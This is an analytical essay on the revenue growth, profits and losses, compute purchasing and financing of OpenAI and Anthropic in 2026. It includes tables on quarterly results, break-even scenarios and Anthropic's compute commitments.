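The two companies slowed at different times. Anthropic's run rate rose only about 9% in the two months from the end of July to the end of September, then 14% in October alone. OpenAI's run rate grew quickly to about $50 billion at the end of September and was still about $50 billion at the end of November. That was about 20% below its own target, which implies a target of around $62 billion. *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal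 report that both consumers and businesses spent less than OpenAI expected in October and November.

One possible explanation for both companies is that customers have begun to run out of uses for the current products. Williams (2026) calls Anthropic's third quarter the biggest open question about its finances in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* and raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is nearing saturation. Axios reported in *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) that companies were already complaining about their AI bills in June. In mid-October, Blodget (2026) argued in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* that Anthropic had barely grown between July and September, based on estimated monthly figures.

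Four weeks after Blodget's article, Anthropic published its October run rate, which had grown by $10 billion in a month. That is hard to reconcile with a saturated market. But Ramp's customers raised their token spending on Anthropic by just 0.5% in October. If both figures are right, October's growth came mostly from subscriptions or from buyers that Ramp's data covers poorly, such as large corporations and foreign companies. Early adopters could be close to their spending limit while other customers are just starting.

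Limited capacity fits Anthropic's summer better. The company bought $5 billion of computing at short notice in the third quarter, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts, and would have had little reason to if its own chips had been idle. It had also cut usage quotas at peak hours. If customers were waiting for capacity, sales would jump when new chips arrived, as they did in October, but a strong 28-day period could have produced the same jump.

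Limited capacity is a poor explanation in OpenAI's case, because Bloomberg described its price cuts as aggressive, and a company that can't serve its existing customers gains little by attracting more.

Seasonality probably affected Anthropic's third-quarter growth. Spending by Ramp's heaviest users dipped in August and then recovered, and Anthropic warns in its filing that holidays can move its run rate. Thanksgiving may have had some effect on OpenAI's November figure, but October has no comparable holiday, and subscription income doesn't fall when people take a week off.

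The Journal's sources mainly blamed GPT-6.2 for OpenAI's missed target. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of it and recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding instead. Artificial Analysis ranked the model near the top of its index, so customers may have disliked something that benchmarks don't measure, such as how the model behaves over a long session. OpenAI presumably set its target expecting a new flagship to bring in more business, so a disappointing one could cause it to fall short even if no customers left.

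Some customers probably moved work to rivals. Anthropic added $10 billion to its run rate in the month that OpenAI added almost nothing, and many businesses already pay both companies. Google's Neon model has been gaining share on OpenRouter, but it came out on November 18, too late to have affected October revenue. Amazon's open model Ergo, which Forlini also lists among OpenAI's problems, did not appear until December.

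Customers switch in both directions between OpenAI and Anthropic, and not only because of quality. Sacra mentions that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, shifted much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

I think limited capacity and the August lull explain most of Anthropic's slowdown, and competition explains most of OpenAI's. Price cuts played a smaller part, because price cuts and contractual discounts together cost Anthropic only about $600 million. Revenue lost to a rival would matter less to the industry than saturation would, because the money stays with frontier developers. The combined run rate grew about 8% in October, even though OpenAI's was flat.

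### Progress or diffusion

You and Bye ask whether revenue grows because models improve or because existing capabilities spread to more people. Spread usually follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the remaining buyers run out. In the simplest version,

growth rate = r × (1 − s)

where r is the growth rate in an empty market and s is the share of eventual spending that customers have already reached. Growth runs at 90% of r when s is 10%, at half of r when s is 50%, and at a tenth of r when s is 90%.

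A new capability can raise the revenue ceiling. Suppose today's coding agents could eventually earn $100 billion a year and already earn $80 billion. Their revenue then grows at a fifth of r. If a better agent can also do accounting and legal work, and the ceiling rises to $400 billion, s drops to 20% and growth returns to four fifths of r. Repeated increases like this can keep total revenue growing quickly for a long time, though growth in each product line slows as it nears its own ceiling.

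Revenue growth has sped up at least twice as AI products became more capable. GPT-3 was a niche product that earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised OpenAI's revenue to a $1 billion annual run rate in 2023, and growth then slowed to about threefold in 2024. Anthropic's growth had also slowed, to 48% a quarter in late 2025, but jumped to 132% when coding agents improved.

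But better models don't always have this effect. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Opus 5 in the summer of 2026, and its growth slowed anyway. You and Bye suggest that the next thresholds might be agents that can carry out large projects or do office work outside programming. Customer service, whose share of spending on Ramp jumped between June and October, might be an early case. But if that work runs on cheap models, it may bring in much less money than coding.

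Surveys suggest that many potential users have yet to adopt AI. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day.

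25% is the wrong value for s in the formula, because the surveys count users and revenue depends on how much each one spends. Ramp's heaviest users spend hundreds of times as much per employee as its median customer. A company that pays for only three subscriptions can still count as a user in the Census Bureau's survey.

Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier, was about 900%, so those customers now spend about nine times as much. Total quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold over the year. If the two measures cover similar periods, customers who were already buying a year ago account for roughly three quarters of current sales, and most of the growth came from their increased spending.

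This counts against the idea that revenue grew mainly because more companies signed up. It doesn't prove that better models caused the growth, since a company may start with ten engineers and later extend the same tool to a thousand. Better models and wider use within a company also work together, because a firm is more likely to extend a tool that has just improved. You and Bye expect revenue to keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving, as existing customers found more uses and slower ones caught up. Growth would then fade as s rose.

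## Anthropic's and OpenAI's profits and losses in 2026

Customers who spend more on AI also use more computing, so fast revenue growth doesn't show whether a developer makes money. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion came close to covering its costs, while OpenAI's revenue of $10 billion covered less than half of its costs.

### Anthropic's three quarters

Anthropic published its unaudited third-quarter accounts on November 2 in its *S-1/A-1*, the first amendment to the prospectus for its share sale. Most of the figures below come from Sacra's and Rijo's reports on the filing. The rest come from subtracting one published figure from another or dividing revenue by the published ratio.

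| Anthropic, $ billion | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Compute and infrastructure | −3.39 | −5.56 | −9.86 |
| All other operating costs | −3.01 | −5.03 | −7.66 |
| **Operating result** | **−1.67** | **+0.97** | **−0.57** |
| Revenue-to-compute ratio | 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 |

The revenue-to-compute ratio, which Anthropic calls "compute efficiency", is revenue divided by all spending on computing and infrastructure. Because that spending includes R&D compute, the ratio does not directly measure gross margin. Tully gives a ratio of 0.69 for the last quarter of 2025, when Anthropic spent much more on computing than it earned in revenue. By the second quarter of 2026 the ratio had tripled.

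The ratio and the operating margin are connected:

operating margin = 1 − (1 ÷ ratio) − other costs as a share of revenue

In the second quarter, computing costs were 48% of revenue and other costs were 44%, leaving a margin of 8%. In the third quarter, computing costs rose to 58% of revenue and other costs to 45%, so the margin fell to −3%.

Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charge, other costs would have been 33% of revenue and the operating margin would have been 8%, the same as in the second quarter, assuming that quarter included no similar charge. Computing costs grew faster than revenue and other costs grew more slowly, and the two changes almost exactly offset each other.

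### What an extra dollar of computing brought in

Between the first and second quarters, Anthropic spent about $2.2 billion more on computing and took in $6.8 billion more revenue, or about $3.15 for each extra dollar spent on computing. Between the second and third quarters, it spent $4.3 billion more and took in $5.4 billion more, or about $1.25 for each extra dollar. The added revenue also has to pay for extra staff and marketing.

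One of several possible causes of the steep drop is the higher price of short-term computing. Subtracting the $5 billion for short-term computing from the third quarter's bill leaves $4.9 billion for longer-term computing. If Anthropic spent no more than that on longer-term computing in the second quarter, at least $0.7 billion of that quarter's computing was short-term. In that case, revenue per unit of computing could have held steady only if short-term capacity cost at least 75% more than long-term capacity.

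A premium of that size is possible in a year when chip rents rose sharply. If it was 75%, the same capacity under long contracts would have cost about $2.9 billion, and Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.6 billion. If the premium was smaller, Anthropic earned less from each unit of computing than it had three months earlier. Price cuts and discounts explain little of this, since adding back the $600 million Anthropic lost to them would raise the ratio only from 1.72 to 1.78. A larger share of computing going to R&D could explain more, because R&D costs money now and brings in revenue later, if at all.

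Nolan reports that Anthropic plans to replace its short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated infrastructure comes online. That should raise the ratio if sales keep growing. If they don't, Anthropic will have given up the main advantage of short-term contracts, the option to let them lapse.

### What "adjusted" leaves out

Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. This margin fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third, while the adjusted profit rose from about $2.2 billion to about $2.5 billion.

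The adjustments removed about $1.2 billion of costs in the second quarter and $3.1 billion in the third. Of the third-quarter amount, $2 billion was for donations, and the remaining $1.1 billion or so was mostly or entirely stock-based pay.

Stock-based pay uses no cash, but it is still a cost. Anthropic would have to pay its researchers much more in cash if its shares were worth little, and each new share it issues reduces existing owners' stakes. Stock-based pay also recurs every quarter. There is a better case for excluding the donation charge, although it could recur whenever employees give away more of their wealth.

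Leaked adjusted figures deserve extra caution. A few days before the amendment, Mowshowitz cited a Bloomberg figure of 11% for the third quarter, 4 percentage points below the figure Anthropic later published.

Anthropic's cash flow looks better than its operating profit. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same period of 2025. About $2.7 billion of that came in the third quarter, despite the operating loss. Capital expenditure was only $482 million in the first half, according to Tully, because Anthropic rents nearly all its computing. That spending will rise as the company starts to buy chips for its own data centers.

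### Why a $104 billion net loss says little about the business

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104.0 billion for the first nine months of 2026, more than three times its revenue. Of that, $1.3 billion was operating loss and $94.3 billion came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing. Sacra's breakdown does not explain the remaining $8.5 billion or so.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a developer $10 billion and gets the right to exchange the loan for shares worth $10 billion. A year later the developer's value has tripled, so the shares, and therefore the note, are worth $30 billion. Accounting rules make the developer record a $20 billion loss, although it has paid nothing. If its value had fallen by half, it would have recorded a $5 billion gain.

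Anthropic recorded huge losses because investors' confidence in the company raised its valuation from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May. Its investors recorded corresponding gains. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, notes that Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in a single quarter, mainly from its Anthropic stock.

When the notes turn into shares, the other shareholders own a smaller part of Anthropic than if it had raised the same money later at a higher price. This changes how the owners divide the company but doesn't affect whether selling Claude covers its costs. Mowshowitz considers the notes already converted in practice, in which case losses of this kind should mostly stop.

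### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or 150% of revenue, and $10.9 billion in the third, or 109%, according to Dina's account of investor documents seen by The Wall Street Journal. Adjusted costs therefore rose from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion. OpenAI lost less per dollar of revenue but more in total, because costs rose by $4.1 billion and revenue by only $3.3 billion.

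OpenAI's adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion leaves out stock-based pay, which had risen to $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it brings the loss to about $13.5 billion, or more if OpenAI leaves out other costs too. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) gives the $10.9 billion as operating losses without making clear that it excludes stock-based pay.

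| Third quarter of 2026, $ billion except where marked | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| Adjusted operating result | about +2.5 | −10.9 |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Costs that the adjustment leaves out | about 3.1 | at least 2.6 |
| Operating result | −0.6 | about −13.5 |
| Operating margin | −3% | about −135% |
| Extra revenue per extra dollar of adjusted costs since Q2 | about $1.07 | about $0.80 |

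OpenAI's margin has improved slowly since 2025. It was −237% in 2024 and −160% in 2025, according to the audited accounts that Zitron published. Each extra dollar OpenAI spent in 2025 came with 44 cents of extra revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, it came with about 80 cents, but the loss can shrink only once that figure passes a dollar.

Almost everything OpenAI spent in 2025 went on computing, staff and marketing, and much of it went to Microsoft, which is also one of its largest investors. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, or about $6.1 billion, and close to half of its total costs of $34 billion. OpenAI owed Microsoft $17.2 billion in all, and most of the amount outside the cost of revenue was presumably for R&D compute.

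OpenAI's operating loss rose 2.4-fold in 2025, to $20.9 billion. Zitron's headline had losses rising nearly eightfold, which must refer to the net loss. Cape Fear Advisors finds that the net loss includes roughly $40 billion of additional charges from revaluing investors' stakes, which brings it to about $61 billion. Anthropic later had to make the same kind of revaluation. Both loss figures are correct, but the operating loss is the better measure of the business.

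### Different customers, different accounts

The two companies' financial results differ partly because of whom they serve. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage fees, so customers who use more computing generally pay more, while OpenAI also has to serve ChatGPT's many free users.

Because OpenAI reportedly counts free users' inference as a cost of revenue, its 43% gross margin for 2025 understates its margin on paying customers. If free users took 40–50% of inference, as Sevilla and colleagues estimated, and nearly all of the cost of revenue was inference, the margin on paying customers was 66–71%. That is about the same as the 65% that Rhodium Group estimates for Anthropic as a whole, so OpenAI's prices don't seem to be its main problem. Compared with Anthropic, OpenAI spends more on free users, and much more on R&D relative to its sales.

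Estimates of OpenAI's gross margin also depend on whether analysts treat the revenue it reportedly shares with Microsoft as a cost of serving customers. Sevilla and colleagues left out this payment, which was about $2.6 billion in 2025. Including it lowers the margin by 20 percentage points.

The two companies book sales through partners differently, which also affects their margins. If counting partners' sales in full raised OpenAI's third-quarter revenue by 40%, as it did for the run rate that the press reported in September, its adjusted margin would be −78% instead of −109%, with the same $10.9 billion loss.

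Anthropic's and OpenAI's customer bases are becoming more alike. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that business customers provided more than half of its revenue, according to 金融界. Demand for new language and image models also raised its API revenue. Business customers who pay by use should help OpenAI's margin, since they cover the cost of each token. But OpenAI cut the price of its newest models to win them, which reduces the benefit.

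### Why Google doesn't fit in the table

Google doesn't publish an income statement for Gemini, and it would be hard to write one. Google builds Gemini into Search, its office software, Android and Chrome, where a better model may protect advertising revenue that nobody would credit to Gemini. Google also trains and serves its models on its own chips in its own data centers, so the cost of a token depends on how much the company charges itself to use them, and there is no rental bill to check that figure against.

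Google owns part of Anthropic and sells Claude through its cloud business. It is also one of Anthropic's largest suppliers of computing, so some of the $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter was revenue for Google. Anyone preparing a complete set of accounts for Google's AI business would have to decide whether to include that revenue.

### When OpenAI could break even

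OpenAI's adjusted costs were 2.09 times its revenue in the third quarter. It breaks even when revenue has grown enough faster than costs to close that gap:

quarters to break-even = ln(costs ÷ revenue) ÷ ln((1 + revenue growth) ÷ (1 + cost growth))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and both growth rates are per quarter. In the third quarter, revenue grew 49% and adjusted costs grew 24%. In the table, cost growth stays at 24% and revenue growth varies.

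| Revenue growth per quarter | Quarters to break-even | Annualized revenue by then | Total adjusted losses on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | about 4 | $200 billion | $29 billion |
| 40% | about 6 | $330 billion | $60 billion |
| 30% | about 17 | $3.2 trillion | $560 billion |
| 24% or less | never | – | – |

In the first case, OpenAI would break even in the autumn of 2027, with revenue running at about fifteen times its 2025 level.

 

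No company could reach $3.2 trillion of annual revenue in four years by this route, so the 30% case is less a forecast than a sign that OpenAI would have to slow its spending first.

The formula treats revenue and costs as independent, but serving more customers takes more computing. If OpenAI's gross margin is still 43%, as in 2025, serving customers cost about $5.7 billion in the third quarter and everything else cost $15.2 billion, 17% more than in the second. If serving costs grow in proportion to revenue and the other costs keep growing 17% a quarter, break-even takes about five quarters at 49% quarterly revenue growth and twelve at 30%. Slower growth delays break-even less than in the formula because it also reduces inference costs.

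Both versions leave out stock-based pay. If it grows as fast as other costs, including it in the first version delays break-even by less than one quarter at 49% growth and by almost three quarters at 30%.

OpenAI's recent growth has been too uneven to show which row applies. Revenue grew 18% in the second quarter and 49% in the third, when costs grew 24%. The run rate has been flat at about $50 billion since September. If it stayed there through December, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter. If costs grew 24% again, the margin would hardly change. Revenue growth from the second quarter through the fourth would average 30% a quarter.

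OpenAI has more control over its costs than over its sales. If it froze all costs except serving costs at the third-quarter level, it would break even in about five quarters at 30% growth, with revenue of about $35 billion a quarter. But it would have to hold R&D compute flat while rivals kept raising theirs, and its existing contracts limit how much of its computing bill it can change.

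## Buying computing capacity years ahead

OpenAI and Anthropic signed many of those contracts long before they could know how much computing their customers would use. A data center takes one or two years to build, as Amodei pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast, so a developer has to decide in 2026 how much capacity it will have in late 2027. Developers have to wait for more than chips, because a usable site also needs a large power connection, permits and a builder with equipment on order, all of which are scarce, according to Epoch AI.

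Demand can change a lot in that time. In December 2025, Amodei didn't know whether Anthropic's revenue the next year would be $20 billion or $50 billion, according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. By the end of October 2026, its revenue run rate was $81 billion.

A developer that orders too little has to turn customers away, take chips from its researchers or buy extra capacity at short notice, usually at a higher price. If it orders too much, it pays for chips its customers don't need.

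### How much to order

Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. How much to order depends on two costs. The shortage cost is the profit the developer loses for each unit of demand it can't meet, and the surplus cost is what it loses on each unit it orders and can't sell.

One more unit of capacity is worth ordering if the probability that customers will need it, times the shortage cost, is greater than the probability that they won't, times the surplus cost. The best order is the point at which the two sides are equal:

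probability that demand is no higher than the order = shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + surplus cost)

Suppose a developer pays 1 for a unit of computing and earns 2 in revenue from it. Each missing unit costs it 1 in lost profit and each spare unit costs it 1 in rent, so it should order enough for median demand, which gives it a 50% chance of having enough. If it can buy late capacity at 1.5, each missing unit costs only the extra 0.5. It should then order less, so that the chance of having enough is 33% (0.5 ÷ 1.5), and buy more later if needed.

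In the table, demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 80 units.

| Units ordered | Chance that demand is lower | Expected profit, no late capacity | Expected profit, late capacity at 1.5 | Profit if demand is only 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 10% | 25.4 | 37.6 | +14 |
| 40 | 33% | 33.3 | 40.0 | 0 |
| 50 | 50% | 35.0 | 38.8 | −10 |
| 60 | 67% | 33.3 | 35.0 | −20 |
| 80 | 100% | 20.0 | 20.0 | −40 |

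A very cautious order of 26 units yields an expected profit more than a quarter below the maximum if no late capacity is available, but only about 6% below it if late capacity is available.

Spare chips are also useful for research, which raises the best order. If a unit that customers don't need is worth 0.4 to the research team, the surplus cost falls to 0.6. The best order is then the 63rd percentile without late capacity and the 45th with it.

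On the podcast, Amodei used this flexibility to explain profits and losses. In his steady-state example, a developer spends $100 billion a year on computing and makes a $50 billion profit because customers use half of it. If they use only a quarter, revenue is $75 billion, the company loses $25 billion, and its researchers get far more computing than it planned. If customers use 70%, the profit is $110 billion but little computing is left for research. He concluded that developers make a profit when they underestimate demand and a loss when they overestimate it.

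### Amodei's caution and OpenAI's bet

The formula treats a dollar lost as equal to a dollar gained, which is wrong if the loss bankrupts the company. Amodei has publicly argued for caution because of this risk. Anthropic began 2026 with about $10 billion of annualized revenue, which had been growing tenfold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and buying enough computing capacity to match under five-year contracts would commit the company to paying $5 trillion. If revenue grew only fivefold a year, it would reach $250 billion. Even at $800 billion, he said, no hedge could save the company.

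At a conference the previous December, Anthropic's CEO had said his rule was to be confident that the company could pay for its computing even in the 10th-percentile scenario. He thought it would be okay "in almost all worlds", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk*.

This rule is less cautious than it sounds, because it depends on what Anthropic can afford in a bad year rather than on how much demand it expects. In the example, 10th-percentile demand is 26 units, which bring in enough to pay for 52 units if computing is the company's only cost. That is slightly more than the best order without late capacity. If each unit brought in 1.5 instead of 2, the company could pay for only 39. Amodei similarly said that his margins determine how much buffer he has.

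OpenAI argued the opposite in a memo to investors in the spring of 2026. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports that its subject line was "Compute is the ballgame." The memo compared OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 with an estimated 1.4 for Anthropic. OpenAI expected Anthropic to have 7 or 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027. OpenAI had already identified more than 8 for itself and planned to have 30 by 2030. It told investors that computing had become "a product constraint", meaning that a developer without enough of it can't launch new products or serve its existing customers.

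In the formula, this claim means that the shortage cost is higher than one lost sale, because a customer who leaves when the service is down may not return. If that raises the shortage cost from 1 to 3, the best order when capacity can't be added late rises to the 75th percentile. Kim, who often found Claude unusable at the time, thought Anthropic would be hurt by its caution.

Rijo reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter. If the premium over long-term capacity was 75%, Anthropic paid about $2.1 billion more than it would have paid for the same capacity ordered in advance. At that premium, the formula recommends ordering for the 43rd percentile of forecast demand, so Anthropic was right to order less than it expected to need, though perhaps it ordered too little.

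Anthropic still reported $7 billion more revenue than OpenAI that quarter, though part of the gap reflects different accounting. OpenAI's run rate then stayed flat for two months and fell about 20% short of its target, so its larger order didn't bring in the customers it was meant to serve. So far, Anthropic seems to have lost less by ordering cautiously than Kim expected, but that depended on someone having spare capacity to sell. If every developer runs short at once, the premium for buying late could be far above 75%, or there might be no capacity to buy.

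### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's prospectus shows how large even a cautious buyer's commitments are. Its first amendment put them at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet, breaks down that figure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the newer figures.

| Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, $ billion | November 2 filing | November 10 filing |
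|---|---|---|
| Total | 895.4 | 900.9 |
| Due in the 12 months to September 2027 | 69.8 | 70.7 |
| Expected before the end of 2030, including those 12 months | 447.5 | 451.6 |
| Expected later, nearly all from 2031 to 2045 | 447.9 | 449.3 |
| Part of the total that is conditional or terminable | 213.8 | – |

Anthropic's computing bill rises quickly and then falls. The company spent about $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or $39 billion at a yearly rate. Payments due over the following 12 months are 1.8 times that yearly rate. They average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030 and about $30 billion a year after that, before any new contracts.

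Anthropic might never have to pay almost a quarter of the $895.4 billion, because it can end some of the agreements and others take effect only if a partner raises the money, finishes the site or gets regulators' approval. It is much more firmly committed to the rest. Tully counted seven contracts worth $630 billion in the original filing and found that 70% of that, about $441 billion, is non-cancellable.

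Some of Anthropic's firmest commitments are to the three largest cloud companies. It has agreed to minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the suppliers deliver, so a late data center delays both the computing and the payment.

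Anthropic had $13.8 billion of signed customer contracts at the end of September, and had promised its suppliers about $65 for every dollar that customers had promised it. Kahn reports that many of its customers can leave with little or no notice.

### How OpenAI's total changed

OpenAI hasn't published an equivalent list. Altman wrote in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. Average planned spending therefore fell from about $175 billion a year to about $120 billion. Because the two totals cover different periods, the difference between them doesn't mean that OpenAI canceled $800 billion of contracts.

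The lower figure, $600 billion, roughly fits the 30 gigawatts in the investor memo. Growing from 1.9 to 30 gigawatts over five years at a steady percentage rate would use about 50 gigawatt-years of capacity, which would cost $500–750 billion at Amodei's rough price of $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year. The memo probably describes much the same plan as the $600 billion figure, in units that look better next to Anthropic's. But a plan to reach 30 gigawatts is a weaker obligation than a signed contract, and OpenAI had firmly identified only a little over a quarter of the 30 gigawatts.

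### Where the suppliers get the money

Cloud companies pay for chips and buildings before they collect rent on them. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cites industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years. Hyperscalers would pay for much of it from the cash their existing businesses generate, but about half would have to come from outside, mostly as debt.

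Borrowing has grown quickly since then. The Bank estimated that hyperscalers would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, such as future leases and guarantees that their accounts don't list as debt, together exceeded $4 trillion.

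AI capital expenditure is close to $1 trillion a year, and these bonds would cover at most about a third of it. Hyperscalers still fund much of their spending with cash from advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services, so they can survive a disappointing data center much more easily than a company whose only business is AI.

Some suppliers also finance their own customers. Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option for up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years (Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026)). If Amazon invests the full $25 billion, that money could pay for the first $25 billion of Anthropic's purchases. Amazon would report those purchases as cloud revenue even though none of the money had come from outside customers. The remaining $75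 billion or more would have to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors, so the deal is only partly circular.

Anthropic's arrangement with Broadcom, which helps Google design its AI chips, goes further by financing rent with debt. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes $42 billion of notes used to pay Anthropic's chip rent. The 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being payable in cash, so $1 billion of rent becomes a debt of $1.54 billion after five years. Google can also tie $30 billion of its Anthropic funding to revenue targets, so Anthropic might not receive that money if sales disappoint, which is when it would need it most.

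Supplier finance makes sense because Google and Broadcom understand the equipment better than a bank does and profit when developers use more of it. But it makes demand harder for outsiders to judge, because some of a supplier's sales depend on its own willingness to lend. It also concentrates risk. Google is Anthropic's largest cloud supplier by committed spending, owns shares in the company, and guarantees rents on the company's data centers.

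### Whether financing will limit growth

In November 2025, when its revenue run rate was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan. By August 2026, Epoch AI had identified nearly $50 billion of debt related to the plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue took off. Anthropic borrowed none of it directly.

The larger part pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, who committed $34.5 billion in three tranches.

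| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. The proceeds go to the A tranches first, and Broadcom covers any shortfall on them, reportedly up to $29 billion. B lenders get whatever remains, which is why they receive 2.75 percentage points more interest than A2 lenders.

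Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for data centers at five sites. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the buildings and supplies the computing capacity to Anthropic, and Google protects the lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack doesn't pay. Even with that support, the $3.2 billion of debt for one site, Lake Mariner, carries 7.75% interest.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Lenders accepted a young company's promise to pay rent, some without a guarantee. Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028.

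The evidence is good for a program of this size but weaker for one ten times as large. Broadcom guarantees 87% of the TPU debt, and if its guarantees kept growing, lenders would at some point doubt that it could honor them all. Anthropic warns that some of its partners depend on outside financing, and that tighter credit could delay their capacity, reduce it or make it more expensive.

### How long a chip keeps its value

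Lenders who count on selling the racks need to know what a used AI chip is worth. Companies spread a chip's cost over its expected useful life through an annual charge called depreciation. For $100 billion of chips, the charge is about $17 billion a year if they are expected to last six years and about $33 billion if three. The cash spent is the same, but assuming the longer life adds almost $17 billion to reported profit in each of the first three years.

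The hyperscalers generally depreciate their computing equipment over five or six years. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, argued in November 2025 that this was far too long for equipment with a product cycle of two to three years. He estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that chips it had shipped six years earlier were still running at full capacity.

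Both can be right, because an old chip can be in full use and still earn much less than it used to. If new chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, as Epoch AI calculates, a buyer can match a two-year-old chip's performance for 45% of its original price, a three-year-old one's for 30% and a six-year-old one's for 9%. An old chip is worth running as long as its rent covers electricity and upkeep, but that rent can't pay off much debt.

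Scarcity has so far helped lenders. Chip rents rose about 30% in early 2026, which suggests that existing chips were not rapidly becoming worthless. But a failure large enough to force the sale of a gigawatt of chips would probably happen when many other buyers were also cutting back.

### The share sale and the autumn fall

Lenders are more comfortable when a company has plenty of shareholders' money, because shareholders absorb losses first. Anthropic (2026) priced its share sale on November 18 at $83 a share, above its earlier range of $70 to $78. Investors bought 980 million shares, 19% more than the 825 million in the earlier terms. Anthropic itself sold 956 million of them, which brought in about $79 billion before fees.

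Stock markets were falling at the time. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of mostly technology shares, dropped 5.5% on November 5 and ended about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Companies in the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion of market value in the week of Anthropic's sale, though prices partly recovered, according to Morningstar.

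The sale supports Epoch AI's conclusion better than the loans do, because buyers of ordinary shares have no guarantee from Broadcom. But investors had become choosier. Yicai reported in early November that OpenAI had cut the target for its next funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Some investors were then valuing Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from earlier expectations of $2 trillion. Financing was still available, but it had become more expensive for OpenAI, which had the larger losses.

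The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published eight days after the sale, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and therefore more likely to spread stress across the financial system. The Bank is more concerned about how hard it is to tell who would bear the loss if a developer failed than about the failure itself. It also found that the autumn's swings had spread little to other markets.

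### Who would lose if demand fell short

A developer can absorb some shortfall before anyone else loses money. Anthropic could let its short-term contracts lapse, drop agreements that it can still end and move spare chips to research. It also held $122 billion of cash and short-term investments before the share sale, so it now has about $200 billion. That would cover its committed payments for a little over two years with no revenue and no other costs.

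Its shareholders would lose money first, including the people who bought at $83 and the suppliers that own stakes. Amazon and Google would have to write down investments that had recently added billions to their profits.

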